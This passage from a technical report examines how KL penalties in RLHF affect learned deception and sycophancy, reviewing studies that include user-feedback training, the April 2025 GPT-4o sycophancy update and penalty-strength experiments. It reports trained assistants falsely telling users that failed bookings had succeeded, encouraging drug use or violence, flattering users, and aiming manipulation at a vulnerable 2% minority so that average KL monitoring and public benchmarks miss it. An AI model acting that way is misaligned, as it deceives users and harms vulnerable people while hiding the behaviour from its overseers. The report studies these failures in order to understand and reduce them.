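Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have mattered as well.

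This rerun had no human evaluators, so it shows that the reward and accuracy can rise together but not whether people would still approve more wrong answers. It also covered only one of the three cases. For the programs, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not retrain a model without it.

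The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' information was deliberately limited, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a partly informed evaluator. The experiment may therefore be a fair test of what happens when evaluators lack the information they need, while providing little evidence about how often developers train models under such conditions.

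The rerun also shows how much the policy's other options matter. When both models have access to the passage, the reward model can favour correct answers and the policy can produce them. If persuasive correct answers then receive more reward than persuasive wrong ones, the penalised optimum shifts towards correctness. Without the passage, the reward model scores both kinds of answer equally, so the policy can get high reward for a persuasive argument whether or not it is correct.

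### Training on feedback from users

Developers can also train on ratings that users give during conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using another language model to play each user and rate the assistant's replies. The assistant was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already received safety training.

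One of their four settings resembles the example of the hidden installation failure. A user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the assistant mentions the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it continued without mentioning the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

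In the other settings, the assistant encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, left out the risks when people were unsure about a harmful action, and agreed with political opinions, however extreme. Before training, it already often agreed with political opinions, but most of the other behaviours were rare and appeared within a few rounds of training.

The assistant also learned to treat users differently. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement and included hints of this in their background descriptions. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

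The exact optimum under a KL penalty would do the same. The penalised objective is an average over prompts, and the policy can respond differently to each prompt. If 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, the reward from manipulating them and the penalty for doing so both have a weight of 2%. The weight cancels, so the optimal response to a vulnerable user does not depend on how rare such users are.

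A developer who monitored only the average KL divergence from the base model would get little warning of manipulation aimed at a small group of users. Suppose vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations, and training raises the rate of manipulation with them from 1% to 99% but changes nothing with anyone else. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats in conversations with vulnerable users, but only 0.09 nats on average.

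Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to each round of training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

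These experiments show that training can quickly find rare deceptive behaviour when users reward it. They do not measure the effect of β, so we cannot infer how much of that behaviour a stronger KL penalty would have prevented. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of comparisons, and its loss differs from the penalised objective in this report. The researchers trained until the reward stopped rising and evaluated the version with the highest reward. The feedback also came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues say that it is not representative of real users in every setting, but consider it plausible for a minority of them.

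### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

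The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy.

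The formula for π_β shows how changes that look safe separately can cause a problem together. In an invented example, the base model flatters users 10% of the time, β is 0.1, and the original reward is 0.3 lower for flattering answers than for others. The optimal policy then flatters users 0.6% of the time. Now suppose two changes to the reward each raise it by 0.2 for flattering answers. With either change alone, the reward for flattery is still 0.1 lower than for other answers, and the rate of flattery is 3.9%. With both, the reward is 0.1 higher, and the rate is 23%. OpenAI's account does not mention a KL penalty or the size of any reward gap.

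Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and decided to go ahead. The measures in its user trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on which a model that had learned to win those ratings would do well whether or not it had become more useful.

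In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. The later account adds that the company will include tests for sycophancy in its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. These steps concern the reward and the tests, and do not rely on keeping the new model close to the old one.

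### What happens when developers change the penalty

Testing the predictions about β directly requires training several policies that differ only in the penalty coefficient and measuring how often each one deceives. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that weaker penalties generally led to more deception after reinforcement learning but made no significant difference with DPO. There is no known comparable experiment on sycophancy, and the PPO model that Shapira and colleagues tested covers only one value of β.

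With enough suitable data, reinforcement learning and DPO have the same penalised optimum, so if β affects one and not the other, at least one of them has not reached it. It is therefore encouraging that the reinforcement learning results match the formula, but they match only in the direction of the effect.

A stronger test would use the size of the effect. When all deceptive outputs have the same reward advantage δ, the formula for the odds gives

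log-odds of deception = log-odds in the base model + δ/β.

The log-odds of deception should form a straight line when plotted against 1/β, starting at the base model's value. Suppose a policy trained at β = 0.2 deceives 5% of the time and one trained at β = 0.1 deceives 20% of the time. The line through these points implies a base rate of 1.1% and predicts a rate of 85% at β = 0.05. If the base model's measured rate were 10%, or a policy trained at β = 0.05 deceived only 30% of the time, either the reward advantage would vary between outputs and prompts or training would not have reached the optimum. Measuring the rewards directly could help to distinguish these explanations.

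In the equation, the base model and the reward also contribute separately to deception. This is compatible with *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which reports that the reference model's own deception and the reward model's preference for deception generally had effects of similar size on the trained policy.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tests penalty strength in more detail, though in distillation rather than RLHF. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs and can pick up unwanted traits along with the intended skill. In one experiment, a Qwen model learned a task from a teacher's outputs and also began to give misaligned responses. The researchers then tested a KL penalty at five weights.

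| Weight on the KL penalty | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

Each increase in the weight reduced both misaligned responses and task accuracy. The weights are not comparable with β in RLHF, because the rest of the objective measures imitation, whereas in RLHF it is a learned reward. But in both settings, a KL penalty has the limitation that it restrains a change in behaviour according to how far the change moves the model's probabilities, whether or not the change is useful.

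The experiment also included a narrower penalty that applied only when the model drifted too far along an internal direction associated with the unwanted trait. This reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% with no measurable loss of accuracy, although the result varied considerably between runs. A developer can use such a penalty only after identifying the trait, whereas a KL penalty also restrains behaviour that the developer has not identified.
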